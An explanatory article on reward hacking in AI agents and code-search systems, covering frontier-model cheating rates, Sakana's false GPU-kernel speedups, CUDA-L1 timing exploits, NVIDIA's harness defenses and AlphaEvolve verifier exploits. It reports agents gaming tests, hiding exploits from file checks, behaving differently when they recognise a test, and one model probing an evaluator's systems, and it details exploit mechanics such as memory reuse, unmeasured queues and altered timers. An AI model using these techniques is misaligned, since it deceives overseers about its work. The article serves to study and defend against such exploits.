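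METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of its findings, 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. This is a share of successful runs, whereas the o3 percentages are shares of all runs, so the figures don't show a trend. The summary also describes an agent that designed its exploit to erase itself after running, to avoid checks for changed files. This is much harder to explain as a misunderstanding than an agent extending its time limit.

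More recent tests suggest that some developers have made progress. Faisal (2026) reports on a tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the test in 0.8% of scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Gray Swan's category also includes behavior other than checker exploits, such as a case where an agent freed up storage by deleting a file another team was using.

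A low cheating rate in a test may also mean that the model recognizes the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative because the research took only a couple of days.

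Plain instructions to work properly still do little on average. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, such as test examples that also appear in the training data. In half the runs, the prompt included an instruction not to rely on strategies that wouldn't generalize. This lowered the rate of reward hacking by about 6 percentage points, from above 50%. Together with the results for the disqualification warning and the line about a benchmark, this suggests that models may respond more to signs that someone is checking than to a clearer description of the task, although no experiment compared the two directly.

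Asking models about their intentions has also become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on hacking exercises with explicit rules, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. AISI therefore defines cheating without assuming an intent to deceive. The models' written reasoning didn't settle the question of intent, because it often didn't mention the cheating.

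In one of its cases, AISI had accidentally set up an exercise that nobody could solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI found no damage but said the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

### What the agent can reach

NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an agent that can write and run code has many more unintended ways to complete a task. How many of them work depends on what the agent can access. An agent with write access to the harness can change a time limit, a timer or a test. o3 needed only read access for the fine-tuning exploit, because it just had to find the reference weights and copy them.

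The benchmark in *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) separates these two kinds of access by giving agents the same machine-learning work under four sets of rules:

| Setting | Can an edit to the scoring code change the score? | Can the agent read the test data during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring protected | No | Yes |
| Test data protected | Yes | No |
| Both protected | No | No |

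When a harness protects its scoring, it records any edit to the scoring code but computes the score with a clean copy, so researchers can count attempts even when they don't change the score. Researchers can't make this distinction between attempts and successes in the AI Scientist case, because nobody knows whether the edited limits had any effect.

Write access seems to be a common cause of reward hacking. In an analysis of 456 agent runs, *BenchShield* (2026) found that the most frequent identifiable trigger was a file or setting that the harness trusted and the agent could change. Exposed reference answers and weak checks of the final result came next. The agents usually did some legitimate work before they exploited anything, so inspecting only the starting files or only the final answer would miss many exploits.

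Locking the files isn't always enough, because a candidate program may share memory with its checker. Google DeepMind's FunSearch evolves programs to solve mathematical problems. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers behind it, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch found where the harness kept the correct answer in memory, then changed that memory to make the answer easier to match.

Lu and colleagues recommended running the AI Scientist in a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, with limits on internet access and storage. They wrote in 2024 that their own system had "minimal direct sandboxing", although the later account in *AI Finds A Way* calls it a controlled sandbox. A container would have kept the runaway processes and the terabyte of files from causing problems outside it. It wouldn't by itself protect a time limit set inside the container with the agent.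 A process outside the container, which the agent can't edit, has to enforce the limit.

Some developers now apply the same principle to training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a setup that takes only the agent's final code changes and tests them in a separate environment, so nothing else the agent altered can reach the checker. The setup also removes later versions of the code that might reveal the reference solution to the agent. A second model then checks passing submissions for exploits, and those it flags earn no reward.

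These measures would stop an agent from editing a time limit, and hiding the reference weights would stop o3's copying. Neither would fix a timer that measures the wrong thing. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that scored the speed of one function, the model moved an unusual amount of the work outside that function, where it wasn't timed.

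## The AI CUDA Engineer and its false speedups

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing fast GPU kernels. The name refers to CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. Within a day, people outside the company found that one of the supposedly fastest kernels was slower than PyTorch. It had passed the correctness check because the memory it returned still held the reference program's answer.

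The AI Scientist had to edit its code to get more time, but these GPU kernels produced false speedups without any change to the harness. Some of them may have started out as ordinary bugs.

### How the search worked

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe four stages:

1. A language model rewrites a task's PyTorch code as a plain function that takes all its settings as inputs.
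2. Language models translate the function into a GPU kernel. If the result doesn't compile or gives wrong numbers, a model summarizes the error and the system tries again.
3. An evolutionary search looks for faster versions of the working GPU kernel.
4. The system stores its successes in an archive and shows the most relevant ones to the models as examples when they work on other tasks.

The third stage tries 40 candidates per task, in ten generations of four, written by a mix of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek models. Each prompt includes up to five earlier GPU kernels that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest to help the models infer what makes a kernel fast. Some prompts also include an instruction to combine the best ideas from several parent kernels. The whole process cost about $15 per GPU kernel.

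Sakana ran the system on all 250 KernelBench tasks. Ouyang and colleagues had recommended GPU programming for this kind of search because it has "strong verification mechanisms". Sakana also released an archive of about 30,000 GPU kernels, labeled 17,481 of them correct, and suggested that others use the archive to train models.

### The right answer, left in memory

PyTorch manages the graphics processor's memory itself. When a program no longer needs a block of memory, PyTorch marks it as free but doesn't erase it, and often gives the same block to the next program that requests that amount of space.

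Suppose the task is to double four numbers, and the input is [1, 2, 3, 4]. The harness needs to keep the right answer for the comparison, so assume that it saves a copy elsewhere. Then a candidate that does nothing can pass:

| Step | Contents of memory block A |
|---|---|
| The reference runs and writes its answer to block A | [2, 4, 6, 8] |
| The harness saves a copy elsewhere and frees block A | [2, 4, 6, 8] |
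| The candidate asks for space for four numbers and gets block A | [2, 4, 6, 8] |
| The candidate writes nothing and returns block A | [2, 4, 6, 8] |
| The harness compares block A with its saved copy and finds a match | [2, 4, 6, 8] |

Testing on more random inputs doesn't catch this, because the reference runs again before each test and leaves the correct answer for the new input in memory. If the next input is [5, 1, 0, 3], block A will already contain [10, 2, 0, 6] when the candidate receives it.

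A candidate that writes only the first of the four numbers also passes, with a quarter of the computation, while one that writes a wrong number anywhere fails. So this harness detects wrong answers but not missing ones, and a program that accidentally covers only part of the array looks both correct and fast. A model can produce such a program without any information about the harness.

Ordinary programming habits make the exploit easier to find. If a program fills its output with zeros before it starts, any number it fails to write will usually be wrong. But clearing memory takes time, so many good GPU kernels skip it. A search for faster code can therefore remove this step as a legitimate optimization, even though it would have exposed the missing work.

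### How outsiders found it

X user main_horse tested some of Sakana's published GPU kernels. One that Sakana had listed as about 150 times as fast as PyTorch was actually about three times slower. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* also reports the threefold slowdown.

main_horse then ran the two programs in both orders. The GPU kernel passed when the reference ran first and failed when the reference ran second. In the toy example, a candidate that runs first gets a block with unrelated leftovers in it, say [7, 0, 3, 1], and has no right answer to return. Swapping the order is a very cheap test, and it distinguishes this exploit from an honest program, which should pass either way.

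Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, wrote that Sakana's code was subtly wrong. He also pointed out that the company had run its benchmark twice and got very different results, which should have made it suspicious.

A speedup of 150 was also suspicious because it was far larger than a similar effort had just achieved. Six days before the announcement, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reported results on a revised set of KernelBench tasks. METR's agent achieved a speedup of 1.81 with o3-mini, and 2.01 when METR took the best result from any model on each problem.

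Sakana also knew about this kind of cheating. Halfacree's article, written before the correction, says the company had thrown out some early results because the system reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. In the paper, Lange and colleagues write that they checked their top GPU kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial code. If the PyTorch reference still ran first, the extra inputs couldn't have caught the remaining cases of reuse.

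The company posted a correction on X, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* dates to 22 February. It thanked main_horse, apologized and promised a revised paper. It said that the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The amended paper says "a small percentage of cases". Neither gives a count, so an exploit rate can't be calculated from them.

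Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, gave a preliminary estimate that the real gains would be closer to "the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed*. That is a speedup of 1.1x to 2x, similar to METR's.

### The same bug in Kevin's training

The fault was in KernelBench's shared code, so it could affect anyone who used the benchmark. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe the same bug, which they found while using reinforcement learning to train a language model, also called Kevin, to write GPU kernels. KernelBench's harness let a candidate reuse the reference's output as its own, so a candidate that correctly computed only part of the output would pass. They fixed this by running the candidate before the reference.

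Kevin's reward shows why the bug mattered even more in training. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a correct one earned

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{candidate}}}$$

A correct GPU kernel that matched PyTorch's speed would score 1.3, while one that did nothing but appeared to be 100 times as fast would score 100.3.

Fixing the order didn't end the reward hacking. Some candidates called the PyTorch function they were supposed to replace. Others contained a broken GPU kernel and an instruction to use PyTorch if the kernel failed. A third kind defined the required program as a renamed copy of the reference. These tricks gained no speed, but each could earn a score of about 1.3 without a working GPU kernel.

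That can be enough to dominate training on a hard task. The training method compares each score $r_i$ with the other scores for the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The larger $A_i$ is, the more strongly training reinforces the answer. In the simpler version of Kevin's training, the model wrote 16 answers per task. If eight of them receive a reward of 1.3 and the rest receive 0, each successful answer has $A_i = 1$. If only one receives 1.3, it has $A_i = \sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. Training therefore reinforces a lone exploit on a task that the model can't otherwise solve almost four times as strongly as a legitimate answer on a task that it solves half the time.

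This agrees with what Baronio and colleagues saw. Reward hacking was frequent with a small, 7-billion-parameter model. They explain that on tasks beyond its ability, hacks were probably the only answers that earned any reward. This is good evidence for the prediction that exploits appear mainly where the model can't solve the problem honestly, although they don't report reward hacking rates for the two model sizes.

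Baronio and colleagues switched to a model with 32 billion parameters, which still found shortcuts. On tasks that chain several operations, it wrote GPU kernels for the simple ones, such as ReLU, and left the computationally heavy convolution to PyTorch. They responded by giving no reward to any answer that contained the Python words `try`, `except` or `pass`, or that used PyTorch's ready-made operations. These rules are crude, since a legitimate program can contain `try`, but rejecting a few legitimate programs does little harm in training.

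With these repairs, Kevin's average speedup on 100 new tasks was 1.10, based on the best of 16 parallel attempts at each task, with eight rounds of revision per attempt. The average for the model it was trained from was 0.53.

### What KernelBench changed

Version 0.1 of KernelBench responded to several of the problems that Sakana, METR and others had run into. One addition is a guideline for recognizing impossible results. A GPU kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, and the hardware has a maximum speed for both. The shortest possible time is therefore

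$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

Stanford Scaling Intelligence calculates the minimum time needed to multiply two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on an Nvidia H100 processor. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the data transfer at least 0.029, so any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds, no program that did the full multiplication could be more than 1.45 times as fast.

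The limit is very good at catching programs that do nothing, but less good at catching programs that do part of the work. Suppose a correct GPU kernel takes five times the minimum time. A version that computes only a quarter of the output might take 1.25 times the minimum, which is still physically possible.

The developers also made many tasks larger. On an H100, dozens of the original tasks finished in microseconds, so the measured time was largely the overhead of starting the program. The ReLU task's running time, for example, grew from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Larger tasks make comparisons between working programs more accurate, but they also increase the apparent speedup of a program that does nothing. If an empty program took 0.005 milliseconds to start, its apparent speedup on the ReLU task would rise from 2.6 times to about 1,400 times. A person would notice such a large speedup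 more easily, but an unsupervised search would also favor it more strongly.

METR's quality filters had removed 43 tasks, some because their outputs were nearly zero or hardly changed with the input. Stanford Scaling Intelligence repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced only those it considered unfixable. It kept some odd-looking ones because real programs contain similar operations. The new version also offers a wider range of random inputs, though the old distribution remains the default.

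The developers write that new exploits, often harder to detect, appear after they patch the known ones, and they recommend inspecting any high-scoring output by hand. Running the programs in the wrong order is also still an easy mistake in a new harness. At the 2025 AI Engineer conference, Serrino was still warning about apparent gains that come from reusing the original program's result.

### The revised figures

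Sakana's revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, appeared in September 2025. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an updated system with newer models on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

The exclusions were extensive. Their lists contain 88 of the 200 tasks, and if both figures are simple averages, the excluded tasks must have averaged about 5.2. The three most spectacular results in the original paper are all on the lists:

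| Task | Speedup after translation | Speedup after evolution | Problem with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a diagonal matrix | 39.6 | 56.8 | The reference is needlessly slow |
| Convolution, mean, softmax, tanh | 59.2 | 84.0 | The answer is always the same constant |
| Convolution, normalization, mean | 112.5 | 84.7 | The answer hardly depends on the input |

A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it only scales each row of the other matrix. If the diagonal matrix has $n$ rows and the other matrix has $m$ columns, this takes $nm$ multiplications. The reference used general matrix multiplication, which takes $n^2m$.

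In the second task, the softmax function rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. But the preceding step reduces the list to a single number, and the softmax of a single number $x$ is

$$\frac{e^x}{e^x} = 1$$

The final answer is therefore tanh(1) times a fixed scaling factor, whatever the input. The system's GPU kernel hard-coded the 1 and scored a 124x speedup in the revised study. KernelBench v0.1 fixed this kind of task by reordering the operations.

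It seems too harsh to call both of these GPU kernels cheating, as Lange and colleagues do. The first does what the task asks, by a sensible method that the reference should have used. The second also gives the right answer for every input, so the fault is in the task. A perfect correctness check would accept both, so neither exploits the checker as the memory reuse did. But they're useless as evidence that the system can speed up real software.

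The figure of 1.49 also depends on a debatable filter. Of the 88 excluded tasks, 74 were excluded at least partly because a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the reference inefficient or some of its operations redundant. Some of these tasks could have allowed legitimate improvements, because removing redundant work is a large part of performance engineering. The revised study also used different models and fewer tasks, so 1.49 isn't a direct correction of the original figures, but it is in the same range as Ha's estimate and METR's results.

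The study also introduced a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench, which tests each GPU kernel with several input shapes and starting values and times it in more than one way. The best speedup on its twelve tasks was about 2.5 times. Kernels for two simple operations got slower on input shapes that the search hadn't used, while the kernel for a larger block of a neural network kept its speed advantage.

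Language models now also review the candidate kernels before the harness runs them. Lange and colleagues tuned three reviewers, each on 30 examples, half of them faulty. The reviewer for compilation errors was right 82% of the time, the one for memory errors 80%, and the one for wrong numerical results 73%. The reviewers are too inaccurate to replace the test, but they save time on the hardware, where compiling and testing a GPU kernel takes at least a minute.

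### Why the false results came out on top

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate can often select an exploit even when exploits are rare. If, hypothetically, 2% of candidates used the memory bug, a set of 40 would have a 55% chance of containing at least one, and it would usually be faster than any candidate that didn't use the bug. An exploit found in only "a small percentage of cases" can therefore account for a large share of the selected candidates.

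The AI CUDA Engineer then used its successful GPU kernels as examples in later prompts. It listed them from slowest to fastest, so a successful exploit would come last, as the best example to learn from. The exploit could also spread to other tasks through the archive, and to other models if anyone trained them on the published archive. The design makes these outcomes possible, but Sakana hasn't shown how often they occurred.

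The evolutionary search did not produce all of the extreme speedups. The two largest from faulty tasks in the original paper were already 59x and 112x after translation, before the search began. The translation prompts didn't ask for speed, but several models made up to ten attempts each, and the system took the fastest result.

After all the automatic checks had finished, people at Sakana made the final selection, choosing the largest speedups from 250 tasks for the announcement. This favors errors in the same way as choosing the fastest candidate. A few false results distort the median much less than they distort the largest speedups. In the amended paper, the median is 1.34 across all 250 tasks, which is within the range Ha gave after the correction.

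## Timing exploits in later GPU kernel searches

Running the candidate before the reference stops it from reusing the reference's answer, but doesn't help if the timer is wrong. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on the measured speed of the GPU kernels it wrote. The first version, from July 2025, reported an average speedup of 17.7 times on the 250 KernelBench tasks. Much of that speedup came from programs that did their work where the timer didn't measure it.

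### Work in an unmeasured queue

A graphics processor takes its work from queues, which CUDA calls streams. Operations in one queue run in order, but separate queues can run at the same time. The main program adds an operation to a queue and continues without waiting for the result. KernelBench's timer put its start and end markers in the main queue.

Suppose a calculation takes 2 milliseconds. If it is in the main queue, the processor reaches the second marker only after finishing the calculation, so the timer shows 2 milliseconds. If the candidate puts the calculation in a new queue, the main queue has almost no work between the markers. The processor might get from one to the other in 0.1 milliseconds while the calculation is still running. Compared with a reference that also takes 2 milliseconds, the candidate appears 20 times faster, although a user would wait just as long for the answer.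 The correctness check can still pass, because the calculation has usually finished by the time the harness compares the numbers.

DeepReinforce's blog post on its *CUDA-L1* reports that 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) did this, producing an apparent overall speedup of 18 times.

Extra queues can also legitimately speed up a program by letting independent calculations overlap. A model could start using them for that reason and earn a false reward without having any information about the timer.

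Li and colleagues had taken unusual care over their measurements. They gave each candidate a processor to itself and ran it for 30 minutes, alternating with the reference in random order, usually for tens of thousands of runs or more. They divided the results into seven groups, discarded the candidate if the groups disagreed too much, and took the median of the group averages. If the speedup was more than threefold, they repeated the test on a second processor and accepted the result only if the second measurement was within 10% of the first.

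All of these precautions deal with random error. An unmeasured queue causes a systematic error, which gives nearly the same false time in every run and on every processor, so averaging more runs reduces the variation but does not remove the error.

The training method also gave an exploit two ways to spread. One was the reward, which reinforced whatever measured fastest. The other was the prompt, which showed the model two earlier programs with their scores and asked it to explain which was faster and why. The system sorted earlier programs into groups by speedup and chose a group with probability

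$$P(\text{group } i) \propto e^{s_i/\tau}$$

where $s_i$ is the group's average speedup and $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favors high scores. If $\tau$ were 5, a group with a speedup of 18 would be 27 times as likely to be the first choice as a group with a speedup of 1.5.

### Other exploits in CUDA-L1, and the repairs

Some programs shrank the problem by changing settings that each KernelBench task fixes, such as the batch size (the number of examples processed at once). Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 leaves only an eighth of the work. Other programs saved a result and returned it again when the next input arrived at the same memory address.

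DeepReinforce added rules to the prompt against reusing earlier results and changing the problem's settings. It found that changing the prompt wasn't enough to prevent the use of extra queues, much as METR had found with o3, so it changed the harness. The harness now checks whether a candidate has created new queues and synchronizes them all, so that the measured time includes their work.

The current version of the paper gives much lower figures:

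| Speedup on KernelBench | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Median | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| Maximum | 449 | 120 |

The average fell by more than 80%, but the median fell by only about 20%. That makes sense if most programs were unaffected and a minority had enormous false speedups.

A user outside the team tested some of the programs and reported the same timing fault on the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1*. The user also said that some programs gave correct answers during the warm-up runs and wrong ones afterwards, and that others were faster only because they switched on PyTorch features that the reference could have used as well. After correcting for these problems, the user found speedups below 1.5× on the five tasks tested. The developers replied that they had fixed the timing and added comparisons with PyTorch's own optimized modes.

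Five tasks is a small sample, but the user's result is consistent with the new median. The new average of 3.12 may still be too high, because KernelBench contains the faulty tasks that more than doubled the average in Sakana's revised study.

### What NVIDIA's harness rejected

By March 2026, NVIDIA had built a harness with specific defenses against these exploits. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. They prompted agents to write faster versions of the PyTorch references and did not use reinforcement learning on the scores. Several agents worked on each task independently, and agents in the next round could build on any valid solution from the previous round.

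The harness and a language model that reviewed the code rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, so there were about 4,060 in total. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that Lin and colleagues counted each rejected submission once.

| Exploit | Rejected | Share of all submissions | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter limits on numerical error |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Checking the functions' memory addresses before and after the run |
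| Unmeasured queues | 100 | 2.5% | Banning extra queues and waiting for unfinished work |
| Cached outputs | 67 | 1.6% | Copying the inputs to a new address for every run |
| Other types | 29 | 0.7% | Counting threads, repeating the correctness check with new inputs, reviewing the code |

Altering the timing functions is the only exploit in the first four rows that counts as tampering. A Python program can replace functions that other code in the same process uses, including the one that reports elapsed time. NVIDIA's harness records the memory addresses of the critical functions and checks afterwards that they haven't changed.

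Caching works because the harness runs each program many times, with ten warm-up runs and 50 timed ones, and repeats the whole procedure three times. A program can calculate the answer once, store it under the input's memory address and copy it in every later run. The harness prevents this by shifting the address by 256 bytes each time, so the stored address never matches. A more sophisticated program could check the data itself instead of the address, and Lin and colleagues rely on the reviewing model to catch that.

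One of the more complicated queue exploits involved a CUDA graph, a recording of GPU operations that a program can replay with little overhead. PyTorch makes the recording in a separate queue, but the candidate didn't pass that queue to the library doing the calculation. The calculation therefore ran once, outside the recording, and left the right answer in memory. The recording was empty, so every timed replay did nothing. Lin and colleagues call this variant "particularly sophisticated", but forgetting to pass on a queue is also an ordinary programming mistake and would produce the same result.

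The less common types included moving work to background threads and skipping the calculation once the program had passed its first correctness check. Lin and colleagues also list delayed computation, in which a program returns a placeholder and does the arithmetic only during the correctness check, so the timed runs don't include it.

The count of 589 covers only what the defenses caught, and it could include some honest programs that the reviewing model misjudged. Lin and colleagues also saw submissions that contained precompiled machine code disguised as text, which gets around any review of the source code. A person therefore has to inspect every program before it can become a new baseline for the benchmark.

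### Is lower precision cheating?

The largest category in NVIDIA's count, and the most debatable, is doing a 32-bit task in 16 bits. AI programs commonly store numbers in either size. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number in the FP16 format holds about three, but graphics processors can move and multiply 16-bit numbers much faster. A program can therefore save time by computing in 16 bits and converting the answer back at the end, which restores the format but not the lost digits.

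In FP16, one third becomes about 0.33325, an error of 0.024%. A harness that allows errors of 1% would accept this, while a stricter one might not. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, set explicit limits for each number format in their benchmark for Huawei's Ascend AI processors. They measure the relative error of each number in the output,

$$e_i = \frac{|\hat y_i-y_i|}{|y_i|+10^{-7}}$$

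where $\hat y_i$ is the candidate's answer and $y_i$ is the reference's. For 32-bit outputs, the basic test requires an average error below $2^{-13}$, or about 0.012%. For FP16 outputs, the limit is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.098%. Merely rounding correct answers to FP16 typically causes an average error of about 0.017%, which is too much for the 32-bit test but well within the FP16 one.

The argument for allowing lower precision is that it saves real time for anyone who doesn't need seven digits, unlike a hidden queue or an altered timer, which gives users no benefit. Engineers deliberately trade precision for speed, and Lin and colleagues accept this as long as the input and output formats match and the errors stay within tight limits.

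A task that specifies 32-bit numbers may do so for a reason, and a 16-bit program has an unfair advantage over a 32-bit reference. Using 16 bits and hiding it is cheating if the task explicitly requires 32-bit calculation. If the harness's error limit is the only guide, the program has used an unstated tolerance, and the benchmark needs correcting. Excluding the 259 lower-precision cases reduces NVIDIA's rejection rate from 14.5% to about 8.1%, which is a better estimate of how often the agents produced false times.

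Even a carefully chosen tolerance can be wrong for a particular use. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written GPU kernels inside the frameworks that run real language models. One kernel added numbers in a different order from the original and rounded them differently. The order can slightly change the result because a computer rounds after each addition. The kernel passed all its unit tests, but the small errors built up over dozens of layers and thousands of steps of text generation, and the language model got worse at math problems.

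That program was an inaccurate calculation that the tests were too lenient to catch, not an exploit. Such errors were common. On average across five models, fewer than half of the GPU kernels that passed every unit test preserved the language model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues argue that the acceptable error depends on where a kernel is used, so no test of the kernel alone can determine it.

### A trained model and prompted agents

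CUDA-L1's exploit rate was 32.8%, counting only exploits that used extra queues. NVIDIA's rate was 14.5% across all exploits but 2.5% for extra queues alone, about a thirteenth of CUDA-L1's. This gap does not by itself show that reinforcement learning makes models much more likely to exploit a timer.

There is a simpler possible explanation. The 82 programs in CUDA-L1 come from a set of 250 for 250 tasks, and the search favored the fastest programs. NVIDIA's 2.5% is a share of all submissions, good and bad, of which there were about 17 per task. If each had an independent 2.5% chance of using an unmeasured queue, the chance that a task had at least one would be

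$$1-(1-0.025)^{17} \approx 35\%$$

With no defenses, a search that kept the fastest submission for each task would then have kept a false result on about a third of the tasks, nearly the same share as CUDA-L1. Real exploits probably cluster on some tasks, which would lower that share, but selection alone could still account for much of the difference.

The harnesses also differed. CUDA-L1's original harness rewarded extra queues, so training reinforced them and the prompts showed them as good examples. NVIDIA's harness rejected them, and the next round of agents received only valid solutions. Separating the effects of training and harness would require running a trained model and a prompted one on both harnesses.

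The first version of *CUDA-L1* contains part of that experiment. Li and colleagues ran an evolutionary search with unmodified models on the same tasks. The best of these, DeepSeek-R1, reached an average speedup of 5.16 and a median of 1.34, compared with 17.7 and 1.81 for the trained model. The researchers took this as evidence that training is necessary for the best performance. But the medians are much closer than the averages, and because the timer was faulty, a higher average could come from writing better programs or from hiding more work.

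This is a good example of the earlier prediction that exploits will often win by an implausible margin when a search keeps the highest score. It is weaker evidence on whether reinforcement learning made the exploit more common, because the published figures don't show how often the exploit occurred over the course of training.

### Defenses that became standard

SOL-ExecBench and CANN Bench come from competing chip makers but share many defenses. Both run each submission in a separate process, protect the timing functions and check that the output is an ordinary PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers) rather than a stand-in that delays the calculation. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds similar checks into an environment for training models with reinforcement learning.

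Both benchmarks also replace the raw speedup with a score tied to the hardware's limits. If $T_b$ is the baseline's time, $T_k$ the candidate's and $T_{\min}$ the shortest time the hardware allows, then

$$S = \frac{T_b-T_{\min}}{(T_k-T_{\min})+(T_b-T_{\min})}$$

If the baseline is 100 microseconds and the hardware limit is 50, a program that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A program that does nothing and appears to take 1 microsecond would show a 100-fold speedup, but it triggers an audit under the new system because it is faster than the hardware allows. Such audits are necessary because physically impossible scores got past the checks in the live competitions that Baslak and colleagues studied. But a program that hides just enough work to appear to take 55 microseconds would score 0.91 and look well optimized.

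Running each submission in its own process stops it from interfering with later ones. It doesn't protect a timer in the same process, so NVIDIA has to check for altered functions. Huang and colleagues move the timer out of that process. They install the candidate in a framework that runs a language model, and a separate program sends the model a request and measures how long the reply takes.

This makes it much harder to hide work. If the candidate moves a calculation to another queue or thread, either the reply has to wait for it or the model continues with the wrong numbers. Saved answers soon become wrong, because the data change with every step of text generation. The candidate also can't reach the timer or the program that tests the model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues base this argument on the design and don't count blocked attacks, but their reasoning is convincing for the exploits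 in NVIDIA's table.

The main drawback of timing the full system is a weaker signal. If a GPU kernel accounts for 5% of the time the model takes to reply, making the kernel twice as fast makes the whole system only 2.6% faster. Making it 10% faster improves the system by about 0.5%, less than the variation of about 1% in Huang and colleagues' repeated measurements. A search that depends on small improvements would have trouble finding them this way, so it makes more sense to use the full system as a final test.

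### What still gets through

Neither NVIDIA nor Huawei has a complete solution for extra queues. NVIDIA bans them, which also excludes some legitimate programs, so candidates can't always use the same methods as the baseline they have to beat. Gao and colleagues restrict extra queues because their software can't yet reliably observe every queue, and they leave precompiled code to manual review.

CANN Bench can repeat the correctness check with new inputs, which would catch a program that calculates once and then returns the saved result, but by default it runs the check only once. The benchmark's planned leaderboard will add 80 hidden test cases for each operation to the 20 public ones, so a program that memorizes the public cases should fail there.

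The startup Wafer adopted most of its checks from DeepReinforce, but a faulty GPU kernel passed them all. One of the borrowed checks ran a kernel several times and compared the timings to detect hidden queues. It discarded the outputs of the repeated runs, so it could not detect whether they differed. Wafer noticed the fault only because the speed looked wrong. The kernel would not run on a newer version of the processor's software because it requested more shared memory than the hardware allowed. Wafer now compares the outputs as well.

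Better timing also can't catch programs that really are as fast as measured but don't contain the work the task asked for. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six kinds of exploit from reinforcement learning. One was the direct call to PyTorch that Kevin had also used. In others, the model's program defined a GPU kernel and never ran it, ran one and ignored the result, or passed PyTorch's finished answer through a GPU kernel that only copied it. To catch these exploits, a harness has to establish which code did the calculation. CANN Bench therefore gives credit for speed only if it can attribute the measured work to the submitted program.

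## AlphaEvolve and errors in numerical verifiers

The kind of evolutionary search that produced false speedups for GPU kernels can also look for mathematical objects, which are scored without a timer. Google DeepMind (2025) announced one system that does this, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of them, matched 36 and fell short on the rest. It also exploited several of its verifiers, the programs that scored its answers. Terence Tao, one of the researchers, wrote in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding such exploits.

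### How the search works

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a starting program and a verifier. A language model edits the program, the program outputs an object such as a set of points, and the verifier scores the object. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) emphasizes that AlphaEvolve searches for code that produces a good object rather than for the object itself. This helps because short programs can describe many good objects.

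For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a lightweight numerical search through millions of objects. This puts far more optimization pressure on the verifier than the number of model calls suggests. A program can also exploit a rounding error without any part of the system identifying it, because simply following the score can lead to the error.

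### A worked case: triangles in graphs

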